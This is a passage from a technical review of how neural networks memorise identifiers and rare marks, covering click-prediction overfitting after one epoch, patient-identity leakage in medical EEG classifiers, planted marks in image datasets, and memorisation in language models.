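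Neither kind of data is guaranteed to have a core feature that predicts every label. The same user may click on an advertisement one day and ignore it the next, and a disease may leave no reliable trace in a recording. The studies below therefore show how models come to rely on identifiers, but not whether they would do so if a fully predictive pattern were available.

### User and item numbers as inputs

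Online shops and advertisers use click-prediction models to estimate how likely a user is to click on an item. Most of the inputs are ID numbers, such as those of the item, its category and the items the user clicked before. The size of an ID number means nothing, so the model gives each ID its own short list of adjustable numbers, called an embedding. To process an example, the model looks up the embeddings of its IDs, averages the ones in the click history, joins the results end to end and passes them to a fully connected network. Training adjusts both the network and the embeddings, but an ID's embedding is trained only on examples that contain that ID.

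Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models*, studied about 10 million examples from Alibaba's advertising system. Some input fields had a few possible values, and others had millions.

| Field | Distinct IDs | Average occurrences per ID |
|---|---|---|
| User's gender | 3 | 3,357,690 |
| User's age group | 10 | 1,007,307 |
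| Item category | 8,223 | 1,224 |
| Item | 880,613 | 11 |
| Items clicked before | 21,925,711 | 23 |

Most IDs are rarer than the averages suggest. The less frequent half account for 2.5% of occurrences, or about two or three occurrences per ID. With eight numbers per embedding, the embeddings hold about 177 million parameters, while the network above them has about 27,000. Nearly all the capacity for memorising is therefore in the embeddings.

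### The one-epoch phenomenon

Researchers usually score these models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen clicked example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unclicked one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

In the Alibaba model, test AUC rose gradually during the first epoch, fell sharply as the second began, and fell again at the start of later epochs. Zhang and colleagues call this the one-epoch phenomenon. They also found it in a much simpler model with seven input fields, and on public datasets from Amazon and Taobao. Image classifiers, by contrast, usually train for many epochs and overfit gradually.

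Zhang and colleagues then varied the model and the data to see what the drop depended on. Three things mattered:

- **The structure of the model.** Logistic regression, which has one weight per ID and no layers above, overfitted slightly but showed no sudden drop. A network with embeddings of length 1 has about as many parameters as logistic regression, and it did show the drop.
- **The optimiser.** Adam and RMSprop, two fast variants of gradient descent, were more prone to the drop than the plain version. A very small learning rate made it less obvious, but the model also performed worse.
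- **Rare IDs.** Without the item numbers and the click history, there was no drop.

Changing the batch size, the activation function or the number of parameters (through the embedding length, layer width or number of layers) had no clear effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not help, and neither did weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

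Two further tests made IDs less rare without removing whole fields. Filtering kept only the most frequent IDs and replaced all others with a single default ID. Hashing assigned the IDs to a smaller set of slots, so that several shared an embedding. The more either method compressed the IDs, the smaller the drop became, but the test AUC was also lower. Rare IDs evidently carry real information about clicks but also let the model memorise them, so discarding them is a poor remedy.

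### Why the drop comes at the second pass

Zhang and colleagues propose that this happens because embeddings relate to labels differently in examples the model has already trained on. At the start of the second epoch, the upper layers quickly adapt to this relation, which doesn't hold for new examples.

A simplified calculation shows how such a difference could arise. Suppose an ID has nothing to do with clicking, occurs in k training examples, and ends the first epoch with the average of their labels stored in its embedding. If clicks and non-clicks are equally common, the stored average has a correlation of 1/√k with the label of each of those examples, because that label is part of the average. The correlation is 0.30 for an item that occurs 11 times and about 0.0005 for a gender. The stored average has zero correlation with the label of a new example with the same ID.

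It is also zero during the first epoch, because the model makes each prediction before it has stored that example's label. Training therefore does not push the upper layers to rely on a meaningless ID. On the second pass, the same embedding partly reveals the label, and an example with dozens of rare IDs in its click history has dozens of such embeddings.

To test their hypothesis, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell clicked from unclicked examples using only the embeddings. They turned its error into a measure of separation, 2(1 − 2·error), which is 0 for guessing and 2 for perfect separation. The separation jumped at the start of the second epoch on training examples but stayed stable on test examples. The jump came from the item numbers and click histories, not from common IDs such as age and gender, and it did not occur in settings without the one-epoch phenomenon.

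The most direct evidence comes from freezing part of the model after the first epoch. Test AUC still fell when the embeddings were frozen and only the upper layers kept training. It fell much less when the upper layers were frozen and the embeddings kept training. This suggests that the embeddings store the labels in the first epoch and the upper layers learn to use them in the second. It may also explain why logistic regression doesn't show the drop, since it has no upper layers that could start relying on all the rare IDs at once.

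### Training for more than one epoch

If labels stored in the embeddings cause the drop, erasing the embeddings should prevent it. *Multi-Epoch Learning for Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) tests this with a method called MEDA, which resets all the embeddings to random values at the start of each epoch but keeps the upper layers. Each embedding therefore trains for only one epoch, while the upper layers train for several.

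Liu and colleagues compared two epochs of MEDA with one epoch of ordinary training for five kinds of model on two datasets. MEDA had the higher test AUC in all ten comparisons. The largest gain was from 0.880 to 0.927, on data from Taobao. MEDA also raised revenue by 4.6% in a nine-day trial on the video platform Kuaishou.

MEDA also made better use of limited data. With half of the Taobao examples, two or three epochs matched one epoch on the full set. With an eighth of them, three of the five models matched that result within 16 epochs, one fell just short and one fell clearly short. An extended version of the work, *Multi-Epoch learning with Data Augmentation for Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2024), concludes that the upper layers learn how embeddings relate to one another instead of their absolute positions. The layers can't rely on those positions because they change at every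 reset.

Li and Lyu (2025), in *Adaptive Regularization for Large-Scale Sparse Feature Embedding Models*, object that MEDA throws away useful information and doesn't explain the overfitting. Their own account uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions a model can express are able to match random labels. For a network with L layers on top of its embeddings, trained on T examples with S input fields, they derive the bound

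complexity ≤ √(S/T) · (M₁·M₂·…·M_L) · √(sum of all τ) · (√(2L·log 2) + 1),

where M₁ to M_L limit the sizes of the layers' weights, and each τ limits the squared length of one embedding. With millions of embeddings, the sum can become very large. If nothing restrains their growth in later epochs, the guarantee on new data becomes weaker.

Li and Lyu then ask how to divide a fixed total of squared length among the IDs to minimise the training loss. At the best division, moving a little squared length from one ID to another can't lower the loss. An ID that occurs m times affects m examples, so m times the benefit per example must be the same for every ID. The penalty on an embedding's length should therefore be proportional to 1/m, which makes it strongest for rare IDs.

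Their method approximates this without counting, by shrinking each embedding in proportion to the number of training steps since its ID last appeared, up to a complete reset. MEDA is a special case that resets embeddings completely between epochs and doesn't shrink them at other times. The table gives test AUC for a plain fully connected network on two public datasets.

| Dataset | Method | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
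|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avazu | Ordinary training (Adam) | 0.746 | 0.721 | 0.701 | 0.688 |
| Avazu | MEDA | 0.746 | 0.750 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| Avazu | Constant weight decay on embeddings | 0.757 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| Avazu | Frequency-based penalty | 0.762 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| Amazon | Ordinary training (Adam) | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.834 | 0.818 |
| Amazon | MEDA | 0.848 | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.857 |
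| Amazon | Constant weight decay on embeddings | 0.848 | 0.857 | 0.843 | 0.828 |
| Amazon | Frequency-based penalty | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.871 | 0.869 |

On the Amazon data, ordinary training worked best after two epochs, so the limit isn't always one. Constant weight decay was enough to prevent the drop on Avazu, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. But Li and Lyu applied it only to the embeddings and searched a wide range of strengths, so the earlier finding probably doesn't hold for every way of using weight decay.

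On a third dataset, iPinYou, they traced the overfitting to a single field, the user's IP address, which has 704,966 distinct values. Replacing the rare addresses with a default kept test AUC stable over several epochs. Removing the field lowered AUC at the end of the first epoch from 0.750 to 0.743.

The regulariser is better supported than the theory behind it. The theory's bound relies on uniform convergence, and Nagarajan and Kolter's noise-reversal argument shows that such bounds can be useless for networks that do well on new data. The bound also rises smoothly as the embeddings grow, so unlike the hypothesis about familiar examples, it doesn't explain why performance drops so abruptly between epochs.

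The size of the drop varies widely in practice. *Mitigating Early Training Collapse in CTR Models* (2026) still describes a peak after one epoch as frequent in industrial models. However, *The Evolution of Embedding Table Optimization and Multi-Epoch Training* (2025) reports that overall test loss at Pinterest rose by only 0.13% between epochs. The change also depended on what the model was predicting. The loss for predicting whether a user would add an item to a shopping cart rose by 1.19% for users who had clicked on the item, but fell by 0.37% for those who had seen it without clicking. Adapting the learning rate to each ID's frequency cut the 1.19% rise to 0.23%. The paper suggests that hashing, varied features and the extra training labels from several prediction tasks may protect the model.

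### Recognising the patient instead of the disease

Medical datasets often contain many records per person. For instance, researchers may cut a long recording of a patient's brain activity into segments of a few seconds and treat each segment as a separate example, labelled with the patient's diagnosis.

When a medical dataset has several records from each person, researchers can divide it in two ways. A record-wise split assigns each record at random to the training or test set, so nearly everyone has records in both. A subject-wise split keeps all of a person's records together. With a record-wise split, a model can score well by recognising the person and recalling the diagnosis, which is the same in all of that person's records. This is called identity confounding.

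The averaging example from the second section, with 100 examples and a core strength of 3, shows how large the effect can be if each example stands for a person whose records all contain the same noise vector. Another record from someone in the training set then has a mean margin of 103, with a spread of about 10. The classifier is therefore right practically 100% of the time on people in the training set, but still only 62% of the time on new people.

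If an identifier recurs in the test set, the network can recall the label it memorised, and the test score won't reveal the memorisation. The network has no memorised label to use for new identifiers, so it scores poorly on them. The networks that fitted random labels on CIFAR-10 scored about 10% on test images because none of those images were in the training set. If the test set had contained slightly altered copies of the training images with the same random labels, the networks might have scored very well.

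In the click models, many items and users recur in the test data, but their labels vary from one occasion to the next. Memorising single occasions therefore doesn't help the model predict new ones, and the test AUC falls.

### The subject-wise permutation test

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, devised a test that measures how much a classifier gains from recognising people. It works as follows:

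1. Split the records at random into a training set and a test set, ignoring who they came from.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people, giving all of a person's records the same new label.
3. Train the classifier on the training records with the shuffled labels.
4. Measure its AUC on the test records, also with the shuffled labels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and collect the results.

Shuffling the diagnoses prevents the classifier from learning anything about the disease. It can still predict the shuffled diagnoses by recognising individuals, because each person has the same false diagnosis in training and testing. The collected AUCs form a null distribution, the range of results to expect when there is no disease signal. Without identity confounding, this distribution is centred near 0.5. The AUC obtained with the true diagnoses is evidence that the classifier has also learned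 something about the disease only if it is clearly higher than the AUCs in the null distribution.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test, with 1,000 shuffles, to smartphone recordings from people with and without Parkinson's disease. For voice data from 22 people with at least 100 recordings each, the null distribution was centred at an AUC of 0.95. The AUC with the true diagnoses fell in the middle of that distribution, so the classifier had learned little or nothing about Parkinson's disease despite its high AUC. A classifier trained on screen-tapping data from 22 people also recognised individuals, but its AUC with the true diagnoses was in the upper tail of the null distribution, so it had learned something about the disease too.

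With 240 people in the voice data and 290 in the tapping data, the null distributions moved closer to 0.5. Chaibub Neto and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling more people apart. But the larger groups also included people with as few as 10 recordings, and less data per person would also make recognition harder.

Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, 2021) used the same test on 1,600 hand movements from 20 children with autism and 20 without. With a record-wise split, accuracy was 100%, even when the training set covered only four children. When the diagnoses were shuffled, every result was above 50%, and accuracy with the true diagnoses was not significantly higher. With a subject-wise split, accuracy was 75%, significantly above chance, so the movements did contain some information about autism.

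Cavallo and colleagues also found that record-wise splits can lead to worse models as well as misleading scores. They used one type of split or the other to choose the classifier's settings, then tested the classifier on children whose data they had not used before. Settings chosen with record-wise splits gave 58% accuracy, which was not significantly better than chance.

### A classifier that knew only who was who

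In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026) trained a model on identity alone to test whether that was enough to reproduce a diagnosis. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Their data came from 33 patients with major depression and 30 healthy people, cut into 8,267 two-second segments. The inputs were mainly the strengths of different frequency bands at each electrode.

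Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.9996 when the data were split by segment and 0.939 when they were split by person. Another classifier was trained to identify the person a segment came from, without being given any diagnoses. Looking up the diagnosis of the person it named gave an AUC of 1.000 across people, a perfect separation of patients from controls.

The result shows that identity could explain the inflated score, but not that the first classifier used it. An AUC of 0.939 on new people is high, so the recordings probably also contain a sign of depression, or of something that accompanies it in this sample. Splitting by segment also made the less meaningful score look far more precise. Its standard deviation across repeated splits was 0.0004, compared with 0.045 when splitting by person.

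A linear model can recall 63 diagnoses because the inputs included at least 190 numbers per segment. By the count in the second section, a linear rule can give 63 points in 190 dimensions any labels, unless the points happen to be arranged in an unusual way. Segments from one person lie close together, so a rule that is right about a person's average segment will be right about most of that person's segments. In a separate dataset with four sessions spread over 199 days, Ugail and colleagues found that identity accounted for 70% of the variation in such features, and the change from session to session for 2%.

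### Evidence from deep networks

The Parkinson's and depression studies are not evidence about neural networks, because Chaibub Neto and colleagues used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and Ugail and colleagues used logistic regression for the diagnoses. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026), another audit, also used random forests. When nobody appeared in both the training and test sets, accuracy averaged over the classes fell from 96% to 61% for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and from 92% to 56% for Parkinson's disease.

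Deep networks show the same pattern. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of split to train each of two convolutional networks from published studies. In *Patient-wise evaluation of sleep-disorder classifiers on the CAP Sleep Database*, Ifat, Mridul and Bhuiyan (2026) rebuilt four published classifiers, three of them deep networks, and applied them to recordings from 94 people who were healthy or had one of four sleep disorders. The table gives the results for the deep networks.

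| Source | Network and task | Split by record | Split by person | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookshire and colleagues | Convolutional, Alzheimer's disease | 99.8% | 53.0% | 50% |
| Brookshire and colleagues | Convolutional, epileptic seizures | 79.1% | 65.1% | 50% |
| Ifat and colleagues | Convolutional and recurrent, sleep disorders from EEG | 81.1% | 17.7% | 20% |
| Ifat and colleagues | Convolutional, sleep disorders from several signals | 98.3% | 41.5% | 20% |
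| Ifat and colleagues | Convolutional and recurrent, sleep disorders from heart signal | 99.1% | 39.0% | 20% |

(Ifat and colleagues report accuracy averaged over the five groups. They trace the result below 20% to the way that classifier's code balances the groups.)

The seizure task has the smallest gap of the five. Every patient contributed segments with and without a seizure, so recognising the patient doesn't reveal the label, although a network may still learn what one patient's seizures look like.

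Brookshire and colleagues also surveyed 63 published studies that used deep networks on EEG to detect disorders. Only 17 clearly kept the people in the training data separate from those in the test data throughout, so many of the published accuracies may be poor guides to performance on new patients.

Large pretrained networks have the same problem. In *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) examined three transformers pretrained on thousands of hours of unlabelled EEG. On a chronic stress dataset, an earlier evaluation with the same people in the training and test sets reached 90% accuracy in the best of four runs. Lin and colleagues tested on new people and got between 43% and 50%.

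In all 12 combinations of three networks and four datasets, the person's identity was associated with at least 13 times as much of the variation in the network's internal representation as it would be with random vectors. Further training on the task labels raised identity's share of the variation every time, by 10 to 63 percentage points. When the same person had recordings with different labels, such as resting and doing mental arithmetic, removing the directions that identified people made the labels easier to read from the representation. So identity information interfered with the task, at least for a simple classifier applied to that representation.

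Finding identity information inside a network doesn't prove that the network's predictions depend on that information. *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (2026) tested whether neural models of patients placed records from the same patient close together. For one network, the nearest record from a different recording belonged to the same patient 21% of the time, against about 1% expected by chance, but the result was not significant when the analysis treated each participant as one observation. The figure for persistence, a simple baseline, was 14%, even though its forecasts hardly benefited from having the same patients in the training and test sets.

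Deep networks don't always do badly on new people. In *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, methods based on hand-designed features lost more than 24 percentage points after the switch to subject-wise splits, while a small convolutional network classified unseen children with 72.7% accuracy.

### Is splitting by person enough?

Some researchers have disputed that identity confounding explains the gap between the two kinds of split. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), Max Little argues that people may differ so much that leaving some out of training removes part of the pattern the model needs. The model would then do badly on new people even if it had never relied on identity.

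The permutation test helps separate these explanations, because a lack of variety can't produce an AUC of 0.95 on shuffled diagnoses. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found signs of Little's effect in their subject-wise results, but conclude it can't explain the gap alone. Training on more people should reduce Little's effect. Small samples also make the gap hard to measure. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), an analysis of voice recordings for Parkinson's disease, average AUC fell from 0.899 to 0.723 with subject-wise splits, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.37. Some test sets contained only one or two healthy people.

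In the same 2017 exchange, Gaël Varoquaux argues that the split should match the intended use. A diagnostic tool will be used on new patients, so it has to be tested on new patients. A device that monitors one patient over time may legitimately learn that patient's peculiarities, so it should be tested on later measurements from the same patient. If a tool is meant for new hospitals, whole hospitals should be held out for testing. This seems the most sensible position, because whether a recurring identifier is a fault depends on whether it will still be there when people use the model.

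Even a test on new people can't rule out shortcuts that many people share. In the sleep data, the median age was 31 for the healthy group and 72 for patients with one of the disorders, so a model could learn signs of ageing and apply them to people outside its training data. The best model that Ifat and colleagues found had an average accuracy of 57% when the training and test sets shared no patients, and a model given only age reached 50%. Recording equipment was another clue, because nine of the 15 healthy people had been recorded on systems other than the main one, compared with only two of the 79 patients. Converting all the signals to a common format reduced the differences between systems but didn't remove them.

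## Are features that occur in only one or a few examples memorised?

Advertising logs and brain recordings may contain no fully predictive pattern. To study a case closer to the cows and camels example, researchers take a dataset that networks already classify well, such as pictures of handwritten digits, and add a small mark to one picture or a handful. The mark identifies those pictures, but the network shouldn't need it because the digit is still visible.

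### One marked image

Hospitals remove patients' names from X-ray images before anyone trains a network on them, but the removal sometimes fails. In *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022) imitated such a failure by putting a letter A, five pixels by five, near the top left corner of a single training image. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10, and kept the weights from the epoch with the lowest validation loss, before the network overfitted in the usual sense.

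If a network has learned to associate the A with the label of the marked image, adding an A to other images should raise the probability of that label more than adding a random patch of the same size does. Hartley and Tsaftaris tested this with 100 randomly chosen images from MNIST and 100 from CIFAR-10, training a separate network for each image. In the strongest of the 100 MNIST cases, the average probability of the label was 0.50 with the A and 0.44 with a random patch. In the strongest of the 100 CIFAR-10 cases, it was 0.72 with the A and 0.66 with a random patch. For some images, the A raised the probability less than a random patch did.

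They also designed a score for an outsider who knows what the mark looks like but has neither the training images nor the label. The outsider adds the mark, an A, to unrelated images, such as greyscale photographs for a network trained on digits, and then repeats this with a random patch in place of the A. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, measures how much each addition changes the network's output. The score M is the average change from the A minus the average change from the random patch, and a positive M counts as memorisation.

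| Network | Training data | Highest M | Average of the positive scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.0038 | 0.0013 |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | 0.03 | 0.0093 |
| Small convolutional | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.012 |
| Small convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | 0.085 | 0.028 |
| Small convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 0.058 | 0.018 |
| DenseNet (100 layers) | CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.38 |

The last column leaves out every image with a negative score, so it doesn't show how often networks memorised the mark. The same marked image could have a positive score in one training run and a negative score in another that differed only in its random seed. Scores varied between runs by much more than their imprecision, so whether a network memorises a single mark seems to depend partly on chance.

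The score has two weaknesses. It responds to any change in the output, not just a change towards the marked image's label. A letter also differs from a random patch in ways unrelated to training, so a network never trained on the marked image might still respond differently to the two. A network trained without the mark would be a better control.

The usual measures against overfitting did not help. On CIFAR-10, the average positive score rose from 0.018 to 0.13 with data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), 0.38 with dropout and 1.7 with batch normalisation. Hartley and Tsaftaris suggest that augmentation in effect creates many marked images, because the network is trained on a differently altered copy at every epoch. Some of these networks may also react more strongly to any unfamiliar input, which would raise the score without extra memorisation. On Fashion-MNIST,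 the differences were not statistically significant.

An image's self-influence measures how much training on the image changes the network's loss on that image. It is close to zero when the network can already classify the image from what it learned from other images. Adding an A to the MNIST image with the lowest self-influence raised the value from 1.0 × 10⁻¹³ to 75,000, while adding one to the image with the highest raised it only from 66,000 to 75,000. So a mark can make even a very easy image influential. But the gradient used to compute self-influence is large only while the network is doing badly on the image, so the A probably made an easy digit hard at some point in training and was not simply a redundant cue to the right answer.

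### How few marked examples are enough?

A mark on three images is much easier to study than a mark on one. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) starts from an earlier finding about a face classifier. Its training set included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background, and the classifier then gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any image with a pink background. Anyone who noticed this could infer that the training set contained such a picture.

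Their own experiments added a fixed pattern to between 0 and 5,000 training images of one class, again on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some patterns were small shapes, and others were random noise over the whole image, generated once and reused. After training, they added the pattern to the test images and measured the share whose probability for the marked class rose by more than 0.1, which they call the spurious score.

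With the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly between zero and three marked images for both classes tested on all three datasets, which each have 50,000 or 60,000 training images. Noise patterns generally had higher scores than small shapes, probably because a pattern that covers every pixel is a longer vector and needs less weight.

The networks were as accurate as before on ordinary test images. On CIFAR-10, for example, accuracy stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% whatever the pattern and the number of marked images. When Yang and colleagues added the pattern to test images from other classes, accuracy dropped somewhat even for networks trained without any marked images, because a strong noise pattern makes a picture harder to recognise. It began to drop further at around 10 to 100 marked training images. An attacker with only the network's outputs could also tell more reliably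 whether an image had been in the training set if it was marked, especially when few images were marked.

Planted noise is artificial, so they repeated the test with natural settings on NICO++, a collection of photographs sorted by object and by context, such as autumn or water. They removed every picture in one context from the training set, then put back a few pictures of a single class in that context. In five of nine trials, putting back ten pictures made a pretrained ResNet-50 assign significantly more pictures of other objects in that context to that class.

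### What the core feature leaves over

Yang and colleagues explain the sudden jump with a linear regression model, in which the effect of the mark rises sharply as soon as the share of marked examples is above zero, provided the mark is strong compared with the ordinary variation in the same direction. A reduced version of the model also shows when a mark would have no effect. Let the label be +1 or −1, and let the core input equal the label plus noise of variance v. The mark input has size B in a share p of the examples, all from the +1 class, and is zero in the rest, and every example also has noise of variance σ² in that input. With squared loss and a small p, the best linear rule lets the mark add about

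[v/(1 + v)] · [pB²/(pB² + σ²)]

to the score of any example that carries it. The table uses B²/σ² = 10,000 and a training set of 60,000.

| Marked examples | Perfect core (v = 0) | Slightly noisy core (v = 0.1) | Noisy core (v = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

The second factor produces the jump, because a few marked examples are enough when B is large. The first factor measures the error that the core feature leaves. It is zero when the core feature predicts the label perfectly and with constant strength, and the best rule then ignores the mark, however strong it is.

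The result is less clear-cut for training on the log-loss. Gradient descent adds whole training inputs to the weights of a linear model, so a redundant mark picks up some weight while the model is still learning the core feature. Hartley and Tsaftaris found that M was positive from early in training, as we would expect if this happens. They concluded that early stopping does not prevent memorisation.

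### Stability and feature alignment

In *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, Bombari and Mondelli (2023) proved a more general result about the remaining error. Each input x₁ has a core part c₁ and a noise part ξ₁, which is unrelated to the label and different in every example. The model's output f(x) is a weighted sum of fixed features v(x), and only the weights are trained, until the model fits every label exactly. A network whose hidden layer stays at its random starting values is one such model.

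Suppose we train a model f on all the examples and a model f₋₁ on all but example 1. The stability of the model with respect to example 1 is f(x) − f₋₁(x) at any input x. On example 1 itself, f fits the label exactly, so the stability is y₁ − f₋₁(x₁), the error the model would make on example 1 if it had not trained on it.

To correct that error, training has to change the weights without spoiling the fit to the other examples. It can do so only along u₁, the part of v(x₁) that is perpendicular to the feature vectors of all the other training examples. The same change affects every other input x in proportion to its feature alignment with example 1,

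alignment(x, x₁) = ⟨v(x), u₁⟩ / ⟨u₁, u₁⟩,

and therefore

f(x) − f₋₁(x) = alignment(x, x₁) · (y₁ − f₋₁(x₁)).

The test for memorisation uses an input x that has the noise of example 1 and an unrelated or blank core. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, for two kinds of model, the alignment is then close to a positive constant γ, which is the same for every example. If γ is 0.25 and the label is +1, the stored noise shifts the score of x by only 0.025 when the model would have given example 1 a score of 0.9 without training on it, and by 0.2 when it would have given a score of 0.2.

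Averaged over examples, this gives a bound on memorisation:

covariance between f(noise of example 1) and y₁ ≤ γ · √(test error) · √(variance of y),

where the test error is the mean squared error on new examples. A model that generalises better therefore memorises less noise, and one with no test error memorises none. An identifier is stored only to the extent that the other examples have not already taught the model the answer.

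The constant γ depends on the share α of the input that is noise and on the shape of the activation function. For a two-layer network that stays close to its starting weights, γ is α² for one simple activation function and α⁸ for a more strongly curved one. If half the input is noise, γ is 0.25 for the first and 0.004 for the second. When features have a high degree, two inputs must match almost completely before their feature vectors become similar, so sharing only the noise has little effect.

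In the experiments, networks were trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images surrounded by a border of random pixels, then tested on the same images with everything but the border blacked out. As the training set grew, accuracy on new images rose, and the share of labels the networks could recall from the border fell. This also happened in ordinary fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, which the theorems do not cover.

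Hartley and Tsaftaris report the opposite, that more accurate networks seemed to memorise more, but they compared different architectures. DenseNet reached about 92% validation accuracy and the small convolutional network about 72%, but the two also differed in depth, size and probably in how strongly they react to unfamiliar images. Comparing the same network on more and less data is a cleaner test, so I trust Bombari and Mondelli's result more on this point.

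These results date from 2022 and 2023. Bombari and Mondelli's 2025 paper on ridge regression, described earlier, studies features that do correlate with the label. Most newer experiments with planted or rare features use language models.

### Reciting text

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, so every token is a label for the text before it. For such a model, memorisation usually means recitation. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), for example, counts a passage as memorised if the model, given 50 tokens of it, produces exactly the next 50. But recitation alone doesn't show that the model stored anything particular to one document. The same paper found that some passages are nearly learned before the model trains on them, presumably because they are easy to predict.

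Morris and colleagues define unintended memorisation as the information a model holds about a specific dataset, and generalisation as the information it holds about the process that generated the data. They used random strings to test capacity because these have no such process to learn. At the 3.6 bits per parameter they found, their largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, could hold about 675 megabytes. For real text, they measured memorisation relative to a large model trained on the full data distribution. Models memorised until their capacity was full, after which unintended memorisation fell as they began to generalise. More data therefore reduces memorisation here, as it did for the images with noisy borders.

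Models can memorise a passage that occurs only rarely. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) compared rare and duplicated passages in Pythia, a family of openly available models. Training on other text pushed the weights in directions that conflicted with the duplicated passages, so the models kept forgetting them. This would explain why such passages need many copies before the models memorise them.

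When some training labels contradict a rule, a network can learn the rule before it memorises those labels. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models were trained on additions that included some wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct sum for nearly all the wrongly labelled training examples, although those correct sums had never appeared in training. They memorised the wrong answers only later. Memorisation was necessary here because the rule could not produce the wrong answers. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of English verbs, where "jumped" follows a rule but "went" has to be memorised.

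### Giving memorised text its own neurons

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, asked whether memorised text is stored in separate parts of a model. They trained small models on 20,000 short stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times each. In a second version, the repeated stories also contained random tokens. They used two existing methods to find the neurons responsible for the repeated text and switched those neurons off.

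One of the methods worked very well on the random tokens but poorly on ordinary stories. With both methods, removing ordinary stories damaged the model's general ability more than removing random tokens did. Random strings have little in common with other text, so a model may be able to store them in directions it hardly uses for anything else, much as it can store the noise of a single picture.

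Their alternative is to decide in advance which neurons will store the memorised text. Each document activates its own small set of neurons, which stay off for most other documents, while the remaining neurons are shared. Training on each document reinforces what it has in common with the others, so general knowledge builds up in the shared neurons. Details of a single document also enter the shared neurons, but training on other documents erodes them there. They accumulate in the document's own neurons because most other documents don't activate those neurons.

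Ghosal and colleagues tested the design on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Under standard training, the loss on repeated passages was about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. With the new design, switching off the document-specific neurons closed more than half of this gap, and the model did as well on new text as a standard model.

In a simpler design that failed, repeated documents changed only the memorising neurons and other documents changed only the general ones. The general neurons therefore could not learn anything from the repeated documents. Removing the memorising neurons also still harmed the model, because the two groups had adapted to each other during training.

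### A random token as a cue for a label

Reciting a phone number is different from using it to choose an answer. To use it, a model has to treat a meaningless string as evidence for a label that the rest of the text already determines.

Models readily do this when the string marks a whole class. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a single date into every training text of one class. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The rank of these matrices limits how much fine-tuning can change the model. After training, they inserted the date into all 25,000 test texts, whatever their class.

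| Training | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Date in all class 0 texts | 24,686 | 314 |
| Date in all class 1 texts | 512 | 24,488 |

In another test on film reviews, only half of the training texts in the class contained the token. Raising the rank made the model rely more on the token but hardly changed its accuracy on clean reviews. The model had evidently learned to use both the content of the reviews and the token. But when the inserted tokens made up a tenth of each marked text, raising the rank generally reduced that reliance.

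*measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a 2026 project that used an automated research system from Redwood Research, tested 37 features against one another in pairs. Both features in a pair predicted the class perfectly in training, but they predicted different classes for the test texts. For instance, if all the code in the training set was in Spanish and all the prose in English, a test text might be Spanish prose. One of the features was a random string, "xq7#Kp2v", inserted once.

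Across 1,326 contests between features with the small model Qwen3-1.7B, a single strength value per feature was enough to predict the winner for 92.4% of held-out pairs. Inserted marks affected fine-tuned models much more than the marks' effect on the models' internal activity would suggest. Falsehood and sycophancy were among the weakest features. Adding training texts in which the features disagreed, labelled by the weaker one, shifted the outcome, and the effect depended on the number of such texts, not their share. The max-margin formula for shortcuts also depends on the number of exceptions. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right.

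In both studies, though, the string is a shortcut shared by many examples of a class, unlike one patient's number.

### An identifier beside a usable rule

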